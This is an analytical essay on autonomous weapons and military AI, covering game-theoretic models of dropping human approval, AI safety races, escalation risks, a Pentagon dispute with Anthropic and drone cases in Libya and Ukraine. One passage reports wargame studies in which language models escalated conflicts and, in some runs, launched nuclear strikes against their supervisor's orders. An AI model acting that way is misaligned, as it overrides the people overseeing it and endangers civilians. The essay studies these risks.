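With a = 1.5, a state does best by copying its rival. If the rival keeps approval, keeping it yields 3 and removing it yields 2.5. If the rival removes approval, keeping it yields 1 and removing it yields 1.5. It is therefore stable for both states to keep approval or for both to remove it, and the outcome depends on what each expects the other to do. If a state thinks its rival will remove approval with probability p, keeping approval is worth 3 − 2p on average and removing it is worth 2.5 − p, so removing it is better once p is above one half. Two states that both want to keep people in the loop could each remove them out of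 fear that the other will.

The threshold for p is (a − G) / (L − G), so it rises with a, the harm from accidents. A 10 per cent suspicion is enough to make a state remove approval when a is 1.1, but the suspicion must reach 90 per cent when a is 1.9.

In the game, jamming and numbers give a state a benefit from removing approval, whatever its rival does. A benefit of 1 would reduce an accident cost of 1.5 to a net cost of 0.5, and the states would be back in the prisoner's dilemma. A benefit of 2 would exceed the accident cost, so both states would remove approval and get 3.5 each, more than when both kept it. The game would then no longer be a prisoner's dilemma, and an argument for restraint would have to appeal to something other than the two states' own interests, such as the lives of civilians whom neither government counts.

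The game leaves out several factors. States act on their estimates of the harm from accidents, so two governments that estimated it at 0.5 when it was really 1.5 would both remove human approval, expecting a payoff of 2.5 but getting 1.5. Accidents may also do more harm when both sides automate, since their systems could provoke each other. That would discourage a state from automating after its rival has, but not from automating first. Real states also interact repeatedly, so they can reciprocate restraint if they can tell whether the other side is showing it.

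### Trading safety for speed

Competitors in a race can drop some precautions without dropping them all. In *Racing to the Precipice*, Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013) modelled a race in which teams trying to build the first powerful AI can give up safety a little at a time. The paper suggests that the model also applies to other technological races with a large advantage for whoever finishes first.

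Each of n teams has a capability c, drawn uniformly at random between 0 and μ. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 for no precautions to 1 for complete safety, and the team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI works with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. When μ is large, the most capable team usually wins, but when μ is small, a less capable team can win by skimping on safety.

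Armstrong and colleagues looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices in which no team can gain by changing its own choice alone. In the simplest case, no team knows any team's capability, including its own. A team that lowers its safety by a small amount ε raises its chance of winning by ε/μ. Winning, rather than letting a rival win, is worth s × e to the team, so its expected gain is seε/μ. But it also adds a risk ε of disaster in the cases where it would have won anyway. Each team wins with probability 1/n, so the expected loss is ε/n. The gain and loss are equal when s = μ/(en). If μ/(en) is 1 or more, the teams choose complete safety.

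The model also covers teams that know only their own capability and teams that know everyone's. Setting μ to 1 in the formulas for the three cases gives these probabilities of disaster:

| Teams | Enmity (e) | Nobody knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |
| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
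| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |

In this model, more enmity between teams always raises the risk, and adding teams usually does too. But adding teams can lower the risk when skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut their precautions, and a weak team rarely beats many rivals. With the importance of skill (μ) at 5 and enmity (e) at 0.5, going from two teams to five lowers the risk from 3 per cent to 1.3 per cent.

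Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that the race is safest when no team knows how capable it or its rivals are. A team that learns it is weak cuts its precautions to stay in contention, and a leader that learns a rival is close behind cuts its own to stay ahead. At e = 1, a leader with an advantage of 0.2 over the next team must lower its safety level to 0.2 to stay ahead, which means an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

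#### Does the model fit weapons?

When the model is applied to weapons, safety can stand for both testing and human approval. Military programmes do cut testing to save time. Scharre cites the V-22 Osprey, a tilt-rotor aircraft whose managers ran only 33 of 103 planned tests of an aerodynamic problem that later caused a fatal crash. They were under schedule pressure, and the programme's manager mentioned a funding deadline, not a foreign rival. Armies evidently cut corners on safety even without a race, though a race would give them another reason to do so.

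Other parts of the model fit military competition less well. Its race ends when one team finishes, while armies keep changing their weapons for decades and could restore human approval after a bad experience. Only the winner's precautions matter in the model, but a losing army's weapons can also kill the wrong people. The model also assumes that precautions always slow a team down and never help it win, but an officer who stops a battery from firing at a friendly aircraft makes the army both safer and more effective.

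These differences mostly make the model overstate the risk with weapons, but its limit on enmity makes it understate the risk. Armstrong and colleagues leave out values of e above 1, at which a team would rather see a disaster than a rival's success. A government that is losing a war might well prefer a serious accident to defeat, and would then give up more safety than the model predicts.

The result on information concerns knowledge of how capable each rival is, not how careful it is, so it does not show that states should hide their weapons programmes from each other. In the two-state game with a = 1.5, a state that learns that its rival keeps human approval should keep it too. Openness about precautions can therefore make both states safer even where openness about capability would not. Armstrong and colleagues add that secrecy can hinder the trust that agreements require.

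### Is it an arms race?

Scharre warns about speed but denies that military AI was an arms race in the ordinary sense. He uses Michael Wallace's 1979 definition, under which the military spending of two or more nations grows abnormally fast at the same time because of their rivalry. Wallace put normal growth at 4 to 5 per cent a year after inflation and growth in an arms race at more than 10 per cent, or even 20 to 25. Scharre compares this with an estimate that the Pentagon spent $5 billion on AI research and development in 2020, about 0.7 per cent of its budget.

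In the 2025 interview he put the share at roughly 1 per cent and called the contest between the United States and China a competition in adoption. He argues that in earlier military revolutions, working out how to use the tank or the aeroplane mattered more than having it first or having the best one.

In April 2026 the White House requested $1.5 trillion for defence in the 2027 budget year, an increase of about 44 per cent, according to *Understanding the President’s FY 2027 Budget Request for the Department of War*, a summary by the law firm Greenberg Traurig. MeriTalk's *Senate Panel Seeks to Shift Nearly $69B in Defense Funding* reports that the request includes $53.6 billion for drones and $46 billion for government-owned AI infrastructure. Together these are between 6 and 7 per cent of the total.

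These figures are weaker evidence of an arms race than they seem. More than half of the $53.6 billion is for logistics and defences against drones, and only $4.5 billion is for what the Pentagon calls collaborative autonomy. Task & Purpose, a military news site, reports that the new budget of nearly $54 billion for the Pentagon's autonomous warfare group brings all of the department's work on uncrewed systems under one heading, so it is not directly comparable with the group's previous budget of $225.9 million.

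Congress had also not approved the money by November 2026. MeriTalk's *Hegseth Ties Autonomous Warfare Plans to Uncertain Reconciliation Funding* reports that most of it depended on a special $350 billion package, for which the House of Representatives had proposed only $60 billion, largely for munitions and current wars. A Senate bill offered $6.2 billion for drones and defences against them. Lawmakers have until 11 December to settle the matter, according to UA.News' *US Senate subcommittee proposes $1.1 trillion for defense in 2027*. Wallace's test also requires a rival whose spending is growing just as abnormally, and American budgets are not evidence of that.

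Spending is a poor measure of whether people are losing control. Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology officer, has said that if Congress refuses the special funding, the department would consider giving up some expensive conventional weapons to pay for drones, according to ExecutiveGov's *Pentagon Eyes $50B to Scale Autonomous Weapons Production*. Total spending might then hardly change while each operator became responsible for more weapons. Setting an air-defence battery to fire without approval costs nothing. Scharre's budget figure is therefore good evidence against the claim that AI is bankrupting the great powers, but we can learn little from it about the arms race in speed that worries him.

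CEPA, a policy institute, raises a different doubt. It points out that the leading AI companies are not building weapons, and that people can support any story about who is winning by choosing selectively from the many statistics available. The second point is sound, but the first is weaker now that Hegseth's strategy calls for the newest commercial models to reach the armed forces within 30 days of public release, under contracts that permit "any lawful use".

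Simmons-Edler, Badman and colleagues (2024) reply most directly to the sceptics in *AI-Powered Autonomous Weapons Risk Geopolitical Instability and Threaten AI Research*. They argue that the world could enter an arms race in autonomous weapons without realising it, because the public pays little attention and governments reveal little. They say China and Russia aim to begin major automation of their forces between 2028 and 2030. Scharre's figures for 2020 and 2025 can't refute this argument, because it is about where things are heading. But stated goals are weak evidence of what armies will field, and automating a force can mean driverless supply trucks as well as weapons that choose their targets.

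#### Does talk of a race create one?

Some critics think the label "AI arms race" does harm whether or not it is accurate. Pascal and Hwang (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence Isn't an Arms Race*, argued that a mix of competition and cooperation would serve American interests better than an arms-race approach. Scharre advised governments to avoid claims of an arms race because such claims may encourage rivals to take shortcuts in testing and human control.

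The law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) take the criticism furthest in *The AI Race Isn't Real*. They argue that the race metaphor implies a finish line that does not exist, and that any lead would be short because knowledge about AI spreads. OpenAI released its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, and the Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable one four months later. Every investment made in the name of the race looks aggressive to the other side, which invests in response, so believing in a race helps create one. Arbel and Tokson expect people under this pressure to delegate too much to AI agents for the sake of speed.

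The two-state game helps show when they would be right. With a = 1.5, a government that persuades its rival that it will remove approval can push the rival's estimate of that chance above one half. The rival then removes approval in self-defence, so talk alone has changed the outcome. With a = 0.5 both states remove approval whatever they say, and with a = 3 neither does. Talk can also matter by persuading officials that accidents will do less harm than they really will. Hegseth's instruction about imperfect alignment comes close to this, because it settles in advance, for every system, that delay is the greater risk.

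The argument about leaks partly applies to weapons. If a rival soon copies a faster system, the gain G is temporary, and both states are left with the harm from accidents and no advantage. But Arbel and Tokson concede that leads in stealth aircraft have lasted for decades, because they depend on factories and experience as well as ideas. A temporary lead may also be enough to win a war, which is closer to a finish line than anything in the commercial market. Charles Glaser, a scholar of the security dilemma whom Scharre cites, holds that competing is sometimes rational even when rivals will arm in response.

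Different language would not reduce jamming or the shortage of operators either. Arbel and Tokson do not measure how much race talk has changed any army's decisions, and its influence would be hard to separate from that of the other side's real weapons. Governments also have reasons to trust each other's actions more than their words. Scharre suggests that they send costly signals, such as investing in the people and facilities that test military AI. A state that planned to drop human approval could easily publish a reassuring statement, but it would have less reason to pay for thorough testing first.

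## What reasons do armed forces have to keep people in the loop?

An army has reasons to test its weapons thoroughly and keep people in control of them even if no rival is watching. Much of the harm from accidents (*a* in the two-state game) falls on the army that owns the weapon, which may kill that army's own soldiers or draw it into a fight that nobody ordered. Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, argues that "militaries want their systems to work" and like to have full control over them. Leaders also avoid limiting their own choices in a crisis, because they want to decide for themselves whether a war grows. Horowitz considers the difficulty of fully validating AI a key obstacle to its adoption in the American military.

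He is writing mainly about nuclear weapons, where caution is greatest. In 2016, Robin Rand, then head of the US Air Force's Global Strike Command, said he liked "the man in the loop" very much on the planned B-21 bomber, particularly for its nuclear missions. Commanders have less reason to be so careful with a cheap drone, but it still has to work. Kallenborn's *Swords and Shields* describes the Uran-9, an uncrewed Russian combat vehicle that did badly in Syria. It struggled to spot enemies more than 1.25 miles away, its sensors and weapons were useless while it was moving, and its remote control had a much shorter range than expected. The short control range is also an argument for autonomy, because a vehicle that loses its operator is useless unless it can act alone. But letting the Uran-9 choose its own targets would not have fixed its trouble spotting them.

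In *When Speed Kills* (2019), Horowitz examined these incentives through two features of autonomous weapons. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* summarises them as greater operational speed and less human control over choices on the battlefield. According to NTI's *Risky Business*, he said at a 2018 seminar that fighting at machine speed can win a conflict faster but can also lose it faster. If an automated force has a serious flaw, its commander has less time to notice it before the battle is lost.

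### One fault in every copy

Soldiers make mistakes too, especially when they are tired, angry or badly trained. But they tend to make different mistakes at different times, while every drone running the same software will misidentify the same object in the same way.

Suppose an army sends out 1,000 drones a day and each has a 1 per cent chance of attacking the wrong object. If the errors are independent, about ten drones attack the wrong object every day, and the army can plan for that. Now suppose all the errors come from a shared flaw that appears only in certain weather, which occurs one day in a hundred. The average is still ten errors a day, but the errors all fall on the one day when every drone attacks the wrong object. Testing may not reveal the flaw, since a hundred days of trials under the same mix of weather would miss it more than a third of the time.

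Real flaws fall somewhere between these extremes. *Swords and Shields* gives the example of software that recognises an unobstructed tank on a sunny day but may fail in fog or snow, or when a tree hides part of the tank. An enemy can also create such conditions deliberately. Stickers on a stop sign have fooled a self-driving car, and Kallenborn warns that, in an extreme case, manipulation could make autonomous weapons fire on friendly forces. A trick that works on one drone will probably work on all of them until somebody changes the software.

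People who approve attacks can stop weapons that share a flaw from all making the same mistake. If the first of 1,000 drones dives at an ambulance, an officer who sees it can hold back the rest. This works only if the officer has a source of information that the flaw doesn't affect, which the Patriot crews in 2003 largely lacked. Altmann and Sauer (2017) note in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability* that autonomous weapons could kill their own side's troops far faster than anyone could intervene, and that this gives armed forces an incentive to keep people as a fail-safe.

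One advantage of shared software is that engineers can correct every copy at once, which is much quicker than retraining 1,000 soldiers, but somebody has to notice the error first.

### Escalation faster than people can stop it

A flaw in one army's automated weapons is more dangerous if the enemy's weapons also act without waiting for a person, because each side's systems may react to the other's mistakes. Paul Scharre, who warned about accidents and machine speed in a 2018 piece for the research institute CNAS, compares this danger to a flash crash on the stock market. On 6 May 2010, American share prices plunged within minutes as automated trading programs reacted to a wave of selling and to each other, then recovered most of the loss in about half an hour. Regulators later found that one heavily traded futures contract began to recover after an exchange's automatic safeguard paused trading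 in it for five seconds.

A military version might begin with armed drones patrolling both sides of a disputed border, allowed to return fire automatically. Altmann and Sauer point out that some defensive systems can already fire at the source of an incoming attack. Suppose a faulty sensor causes one drone to shoot, every shot draws two in reply, and each reply takes two seconds. The tenth round of replies would come 20 seconds after the first shot and consist of 1,024 shots. Neither government would have wanted to attack, but an officer who needed a minute to understand the situation would be too late to stop the escalation.

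Whether the exchange grows depends on both sides' settings. If one side answers each shot with x shots and the other with y, the number of shots is multiplied by x × y over each pair of replies. The exchange grows when x × y is above 1 and dies out when it is below 1. If one side fires three shots for every one it receives, the other could alone make the exchange die out by firing fewer than one shot for every three it receives. That would take a lot of restraint under fire, and neither side is likely to know the other's setting.

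War is worse than a stock market in one respect, because it has no equivalent of an exchange that can pause trading for both sides and cancel trades. In other respects the comparison exaggerates the danger. Trading programs react within fractions of a second, but an artillery shell may be in the air for half a minute. If each reply took 30 seconds, the officer would face only two rounds in the first minute, and weapons also run out. The comparison therefore fits cyber attacks, electronic warfare and drones at close range better than it fits artillery or long-range missiles.

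A clash between drones does not have to become a war between states. Two governments that have each lost 50 drones can still decide to call it an accident, and that is easier if nobody has died. But Horowitz explains that in a fast conventional fight, a country may fear losing so quickly that it has no time for a reasoned choice about its nuclear weapons. It might then prepare to launch them on warning of an attack, or authorise lower commanders in advance to use them.

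Altmann and Sauer start from the Cold War idea that a weapon makes a crisis less stable if it gives states a reason to attack before they have had time to collect reliable information and weigh their options. Missiles with several warheads had this effect because they increased fears of a first strike, and so the pressure to launch within the 10 to 30 minutes before enemy warheads arrived. Altmann and Sauer conclude that autonomous weapons would also increase the risk of escalation. They reason from the Cold War and the use of remotely controlled drones, so they can explain how automated forces could escalate a crisis but can't estimate how often this would happen.

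### What games and simulations can show

No war between automated forces has been observed, so researchers have used games to study how one might unfold. *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Yuna Huh Wong and colleagues at the research institute RAND, reports on a wargame involving AI and autonomous systems. The speed of the autonomous systems led to inadvertent escalation in the game. Players also put their systems on different autonomous settings to signal resolve, which is a motive for removing human approval unrelated to speed or jamming. A threat is more believable if the side making it has given up the chance to back down, but then nobody can back down if the threat fails.

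Wong and colleagues concluded that crewed systems may be better for deterrence than uncrewed ones, and that machines will probably be worse than people at understanding signals, especially attempts to de-escalate. For example, an officer may recognise that an enemy ship has turned away to avoid a fight, while software trained to track ships may detect only a change of course.

They call their report exploratory, and one game cannot show how likely escalation is. The people running a wargame also have to decide how the imaginary machines behave, which affects the result. As Wong said in RAND's *The Serious Side of Gaming* (2020), a good game raises questions about what just happened and leads players to new insights. The finding about signals of resolve is useful in this way because planners who saw autonomy only as a way to gain speed might have missed it.

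To measure an effect, researchers have to repeat a game and change one thing at a time. CSIS's *Algorithmic Stability* describes crisis simulations from early 2023 that were modelled on a randomised controlled trial. Each player had at least ten years of experience in national security, and the researchers varied how much the players knew about a rival power's use of AI. This design can separate the effect of that knowledge from chance, but it can't reproduce the fear of a real crisis.

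*AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) summarises two other studies, in which AI models made the decisions. In 2024, Rivera and colleagues had five language models act as national decision-makers, who could negotiate trade agreements, send messages, launch cyberattacks or use nuclear weapons. Another model generated the consequences. Peaceful actions were more common than escalation, but all five models showed statistically significant escalation at the start, sometimes suddenly, and most of them occasionally chose violent or nuclear action. In 2025, Xu and colleagues found similar results in 12 newer models, including OpenAI's o1 and o3-mini. Some simulated runs ended with a model launching a nuclear strike against its supervisor's orders, and better reasoning did not reduce the risk.

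These results are a reason not to put a language model in charge of a crisis, but they are much weaker evidence about drones, because recognising vehicles is a different task from making foreign policy decisions. The models were also responding to written scenarios, and newer models have since replaced them. Even a rare result matters, though, because an army that ran the same model in every headquarters would be exposed to it in all of them.

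CNAS and the Hoover Institution ran a tabletop game on collisions between uncrewed vehicles. According to Breaking Defense, the experts who took part concluded that the United States and its allies should adopt new safety rules for drones and uncrewed ships even if China refused or broke them. If they are right, some precautions are worth taking without a treaty because they reduce accidents whatever the other side does.

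### Deciding before the attack begins

A safety rule can also preserve human choice when there is no time for approval. People can authorise a weapon in advance to attack one type of target, in a set place and for a set time. They could also limit the exchange of fire, for example by letting a battery return fire three times before it must wait for an officer. This would work somewhat like the five-second pause in 2010, although it would stop only one side.

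Automation can also give people more time. Horowitz points out that software that recognises a missile launch sooner leaves a leader longer to consider the response. If a missile takes ten minutes to arrive and staff need six of them to confirm the launch, the leader has four minutes to decide. If software cuts the confirmation time to one minute, the leader has nine.

Advance authorisation works best for missile defence at sea. Altmann and Sauer say such defences fire at inanimate targets and repeat programmed actions within tight limits, in fairly controlled surroundings. None of these conditions holds for a drone hunting for fighters in a city.

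| What the limits depend on | Missile defence at sea | Search for fighters in a city |
|---|---|---|
| How the target appears to a sensor | Small, very fast and heading for the ship | Much like any other person |
| What else is nearby | Often open sea, and aircraft that mostly fly more slowly | Thousands of civilians |
| What happens if the weapon waits for approval | The missile may hit within seconds | The fighter may escape, but soldiers can look for him again |

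The same software can be safe enough in one place and disastrous in another. Suppose it correctly classifies 99 per cent of targets and 99 per cent of everything else. At sea, if 19 out of every 20 objects approaching at missile speed are missiles, only about one in 1,900 of the objects it marks for attack is not a missile. In a district with 10,000 people, of whom 50 are fighters, it would mark about 50 fighters and 100 civilians, so two out of three attacks would be mistakes. Confining the drone to the district for ten minutes would not change that proportion.

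Even at sea, a sound authorisation depends on the crew knowing what is in the air. They must switch off the automatic mode, or narrow its limits, when friendly aircraft or airliners may enter the area.

An article in War Room (2026), the US Army War College's online journal, disputes the value of human decisions once the surrounding system works at machine speed. It predicts that overloaded people will approve decisions in bundles, defer too much to AI recommendations, change settings without permission and even conceal failures. They would appear to be in control while making the system perform worse. This is a serious objection to asking an officer to approve a hundred attacks a minute, but a weaker one to having a commander set limits the day before, when there is time to think, unless the overloaded staff can change those limits during the battle.

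### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Armies also want control over the software they buy. In 2026 this led to a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic, the American company that makes the AI model Claude, which the armed forces were already using on classified systems. In February, Anthropic rejected a request from Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, to drop restrictions from its terms of use. According to Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026), which cites CNBC, the Pentagon wanted access to Claude for all lawful purposes, while Anthropic insisted that nobody use its models for fully autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance within the United States.

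In March the Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws. *Anthropic loses legal fight to shed DOD's designation as a 'supply-chain risk'* (Croxton, 2026) reports that this label more typically goes to companies with suspected ties to adversarial governments. The designation ended Anthropic's military contracts and barred other defence contractors from using its technology, according to *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude* in the Romanian newspaper Adevărul. Anthropic estimates that it has lost billions of dollars in business, a figure that no court has confirmed.

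Anthropic challenged both designations and won one case. In August, Rita Lin, a federal judge in California, ruled that one designation violated the company's right to free speech because the government had wanted to make a public example of Anthropic. On 25 September, an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, as Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) reported.

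The appeals court's reasoning was largely about who controls the software. The government had dropped its claim that Anthropic could manipulate the military version of Claude after delivery. *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, says the majority found it sufficient that the company trained the model and could in theory send it updates. The judges also cited tasks the model had supposedly refused, though Anthropic had since resolved those problems.

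A commander has reason to worry about a supplier who can restrict a system during a war. But that worry is about whether the army's people or the company's have control, and it is not an argument against having a person approve each attack. The Pentagon could own all its software and still keep its officers in the loop.

The designation that the appeals court upheld was still in place in late November. On 13 October, Anthropic asked the court to rehear the case, arguing that the majority had stretched a law meant for hostile foreign actors to cover any government contractor. Vincent (2026) reports in *Former U.S. officials urge D.C. Circuit to reconsider decision in Anthropic-Pentagon fight* that seventeen former officials from both parties supported the request and warned that the ruling would "threaten all defense contractors". On 20 November, Emil Michael, the Pentagon's chief technology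 officer, told CNBC that the company was still "definitely" a risk. He complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development, which is much broader than the two restrictions at the centre of the dispute.

#### Does a refusal change anything?

So far, Anthropic's refusal has changed the Pentagon's choice of supplier more clearly than its choice of weapons. By April, generals were calling small AI companies that hoped to take over some of the work (Stone, 2026, *Pentagon’s ouster of Anthropic opens doors for small AI rivals*). In September, the department was preparing to move all its classified AI work to other models by October (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). The armed forces had kept using Claude in the war with Iran after the talks collapsed, which suggests that they could not replace it immediately.

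A supplier's refusal can therefore delay an army by several months. It could have more effect if every capable supplier kept the same restriction, but the Pentagon's response gives the others a strong reason not to. A loitering munition can also recognise a truck using onboard software much smaller than a model like Claude, and many companies can write that software. Suppliers of large models have more influence over programs that analyse intelligence and recommend targets, where the quality of the model matters more.

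### A long war, or a losing one

Armed forces have good reasons to keep people in control, but they may stop acting on them when they fear defeat. Suppose that in the two-state game the loss from an accident is 1.5, and the loss from being slower rises from 2 to 6 because it could now mean losing the war. A state then removes human approval once its suspicion of its rival passes 10 per cent, instead of 50.

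Similarly, Horowitz expects that the less confident a nuclear-armed state is that it could retaliate after a first strike, the more likely it is to take dangerous risks with automation. The Soviet Union's Perimeter system is an early example, although historians disagree about how it worked and whether it was ever fully in service. By most accounts, Perimeter would pass the authority to launch to local commanders if it detected a nuclear attack and the General Staff did not respond. If those accounts are right, Soviet leaders arranged to give up their own control because they feared losing the ability to retaliate.

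A long war also changes what armies know. Horowitz describes a "trust gap", in which a technology works better than people believe. Months of fighting could close that gap by showing commanders where their software is reliable, and they would then be right to drop some of their caution. But the enemy also adapts. A drone that has identified tanks correctly for six months may fail when the enemy changes its camouflage, and by then the officers who might notice are tired and overworked.

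The danger of friendly fire does not fade in the same way. An army that is losing has fewer soldiers and vehicles to spare, so a fault that turns its drones on its own side may hurt it more than at the start of the war. Such an army would want reliable ways to keep its drones away from its own troops. It could use software that recognises friendly vehicles, or set zones that the drones may not enter. It could then let the drones choose their own targets everywhere else, including in towns where civilians still live.

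## Do weapons already in use choose and attack targets without a person?

Armed forces have used weapons that choose and attack targets by themselves for decades, mostly against missiles, aircraft and radars. Ship defence guns such as the Phalanx are the best-known example. In automatic mode, the gun's computer checks whether an object on its radar is coming closer, whether its predicted path ends at the ship, and how fast it is moving. The gun fires only at objects whose speed is within limits the crew can adjust, according to *Mapping the Development of Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2017), a survey by SIPRI, a Stockholm institute that studies arms and conflict.

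None of the three checks identifies the object. Larger air-defence systems often carry equipment that recognises friendly aircraft, but guns like the Phalanx rarely do. Crews generally load the flight paths of airliners and friendly aircraft into an air-defence system so that it fires only where an attack is safe. The first automatic air-defence system dates from the Second World War, and by 2017 at least 89 countries owned such systems.

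The Harpy, an Israeli loitering munition, circles over an area until it detects an enemy radar signal, then dives at the source. A person decides where and when to launch it, but no one chooses the particular radar it attacks. *Cheap Drones, Expensive Lessons* (Sheehan, 2025) lists the Harpy and the related Harop as fully autonomous against radars, and reports that such munitions were used in the 2020 war over Nagorno-Karabakh. An air-defence radar signal is good evidence of a military target because civilians rarely own such radars, but it doesn't show who is near the antenna.

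### How many such weapons are there?

SIPRI collected data on 381 military systems with some autonomous function. In 154 of them, software helped to find, track, rank or attack targets:

| What the software can do | Systems |
|---|---|
| Attack without an operator's direct involvement | 49 |
| Help a person who decides whether to attack | 50 |
| Help a person, and possibly also attack without one | 31 |
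| Pass information about targets from a system that is not known to be armed | 24 |

Most of the 49 systems protect ships, bases or vehicles against incoming projectiles. SIPRI notes that they generally operate under human supervision and use their automatic mode only when people would have too little time to respond.

These figures count models, so a gun with hundreds of copies counts once. SIPRI looked mainly at the largest arms producers and left out guided missiles and torpedoes. There seems to be no newer count of the same kind. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems* (2022), a review by Stop Killer Robots, which campaigns against such weapons, reports that companies in China, Russia, Turkey and Eastern Europe have since become more prominent in a field once led by the United States, Western Europe, South Korea and Israel.

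The software has changed more than the list of producers. In 2017, targeting software compared sensor readings with stored templates and in most cases could recognise only large objects, such as tanks, aircraft and submarines. Automatic sentry guns were the only weapons that used such software to detect people, and they could not tell a soldier from a civilian, though one South Korean model, now retired, could recognise raised arms as a sign of surrender. Recognition software that learns from examples was still used only in experiments. Less than ten years later, investigators were finding this kind of software in the wreckage of cheap drones.

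### The Kargu-2 in Libya

Many people first heard that a drone might have hunted soldiers by itself from a report by the UN Panel of Experts on Libya (2021), which monitored the arms embargo there. The panel wrote that in 2020, remotely piloted aircraft "or the lethal autonomous weapons systems such as the STM Kargu-2" hunted down convoys and soldiers loyal to the general Khalifa Haftar as they retreated from Turkish-backed troops. The Kargu-2 is a small Turkish loitering munition. The panel added that the autonomous weapons "were programmed to attack targets without requiring data connectivity" with an operator.

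The word "or" leaves open which weapons attacked the soldiers. The sentence on programming describes how the weapons were set up, but the panel did not link it to a specific Kargu-2 attack with a time, a place and a victim. Lieber Institute's *The Kargu-2 Autonomous Attack Drone* (2021) notes that the panel did not say for certain that such weapons had killed anyone. Axios' *The age of killer robots may have already begun* (2021) also says this was unclear, but that the panel implied they probably had.

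The maker, STM, denied the story. Its chief executive, Özgür Güleryüz, told reporters that an operator has to press a button, according to The EurAsian Times. İsmail Demir, a senior Turkish defence official, said the armed forces have a clear procedure for giving the final order (TurDef's *Demir Denies UN Report*). But The Independent reported that STM had earlier described the Kargu as using machine learning to select and engage targets. These statements are compatible if the drone can attack on its own and the Turkish forces choose not to let it. Nobody has published evidence that settles whether they made that choice in Libya.

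The same panel listed a Harpy among the weapons sent to the government side in April 2020. The Harpy is a munition built to find a target without its operator.

### What terminal guidance gives the machine

CSIS reports that drones carry out about 80 per cent of strike missions on both sides of the war in Ukraine. Most still have a pilot, but pilots increasingly hand over the last part of the flight to software. UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором*, which relays a Business Insider report from August 2026, describes this "target lock". The pilot finds a target and marks it for the drone's camera, then software tracks it and corrects the course. If jamming cuts the video or command link, the drone continues towards the object the pilot chose.

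The pilot still finds, identifies and chooses the target, but cannot call off the attack once the link fails. If the link fails when the drone is 500 metres from the target and flying at 100 kilometres an hour, the drone will hit 18 seconds later. In that time, someone could walk about 25 metres and reach the vehicle the pilot marked.

Drones can also lose their signal without enemy action. The Hornet, a Ukrainian strike drone, communicates through Starlink, and a steep dive can turn its antenna away from the satellite. Companies also sell terminal guidance as a separate part. Dnes.bg's *Украинските дронове вече сами довеждат атаката до край след загуба на сигнал* describes one such module, the TFL-1, whose software locks on after the operator picks the target.

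Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now analyses lessons from combat for a Ukrainian drone regiment, calls terminal guidance very useful. That is his judgement, not a measured hit rate. An invented example shows how large the effect could be. Suppose that drones hit 80 per cent of the time when the link holds, and that jamming cuts the link in 60 per cent of flights. Without terminal guidance, about 32 per cent of drones hit. If the software completes 70 per cent of the interrupted attacks, the share rises to 74 per cent.

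That assumes pilots always mark a target before the link fails. If they do so in only half of the interrupted flights, the share falls to 53 per cent. A drone that could find a target on its own might make up the difference.

#### Between steering and choosing

Some Ukrainian attacks have gone a little beyond terminal guidance. In June 2025, Ukraine's security service smuggled 117 drones into Russia by truck and attacked several bomber bases. According to Ukraine, some of the drones that lost their signal followed a planned route with the help of AI, and their warheads armed automatically when they detected a target. People chose the bases and the type of aircraft, but software may have determined which bomber each of those drones hit. Ukraine said it struck 41 aircraft, while *Autonomous Systems Wage War*, a 2025 newsletter article, reports that at least 13 were destroyed.

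The same article describes small Ukrainian swarms that coordinate their own attacks under one pilot, after people have decided on the use of force. "You set the target and they do the rest," a Ukrainian officer said. This leaves more to the machine if "the target" is every vehicle in a village than if it is a single bunker.

### Drones that pick their own targets

The best evidence of a drone choosing its own target comes from Zaporizhzhia, a city in southern Ukraine. On 6 July 2026, a small Russian fixed-wing drone called a Molniya killed three civilians near a petrol station there. Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia Jetson Orin-guided Russian AI drone killed three civilians in Ukraine* summarises an investigation that the New York Times published in August. People had sent the drone to the petrol station, but software on board then chose what to hit, and investigators think it chose propane tanks.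 The drone never reached them because it failed to clear a block of flats, hit a wall and exploded near people sheltering below.

So the software did not select the three people who died, and a human pilot might have hit the same wall. The attack matters because of what investigators could learn about how the drone worked. The drone had flown in a group of about six that gave off no radio signals, and the recovered drones had no antennas. This evidence alone would have proved little, because a drone controlled through a fibre-optic cable or flying to preset coordinates also gives off no radio signals.

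But investigators also found a Jetson Orin, a small computer from the American company Nvidia that costs a few hundred dollars. The modules recovered from this attack and from intact test drones were unencrypted, so investigators could read the terrain pictures that the drones used for navigation and the code that listed which kinds of object to attack. *A Russian drone chose its own target and killed three* (Katola, 2026) also reports that the object-recognition code was still readable. Together, these findings make a strong case that no person chose the exact target.

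The investigators belong to one side of the war, although the Times also consulted outside experts and Nvidia confirmed that the computers in the photographs were its own. The number of news stories does not strengthen the evidence. The Insider's *Ukraine documents first civilian deaths caused by an experimental Russian AI-controlled drone* (2026) and Meduza's *NYT* (2026), for example, both repeat the same investigation.

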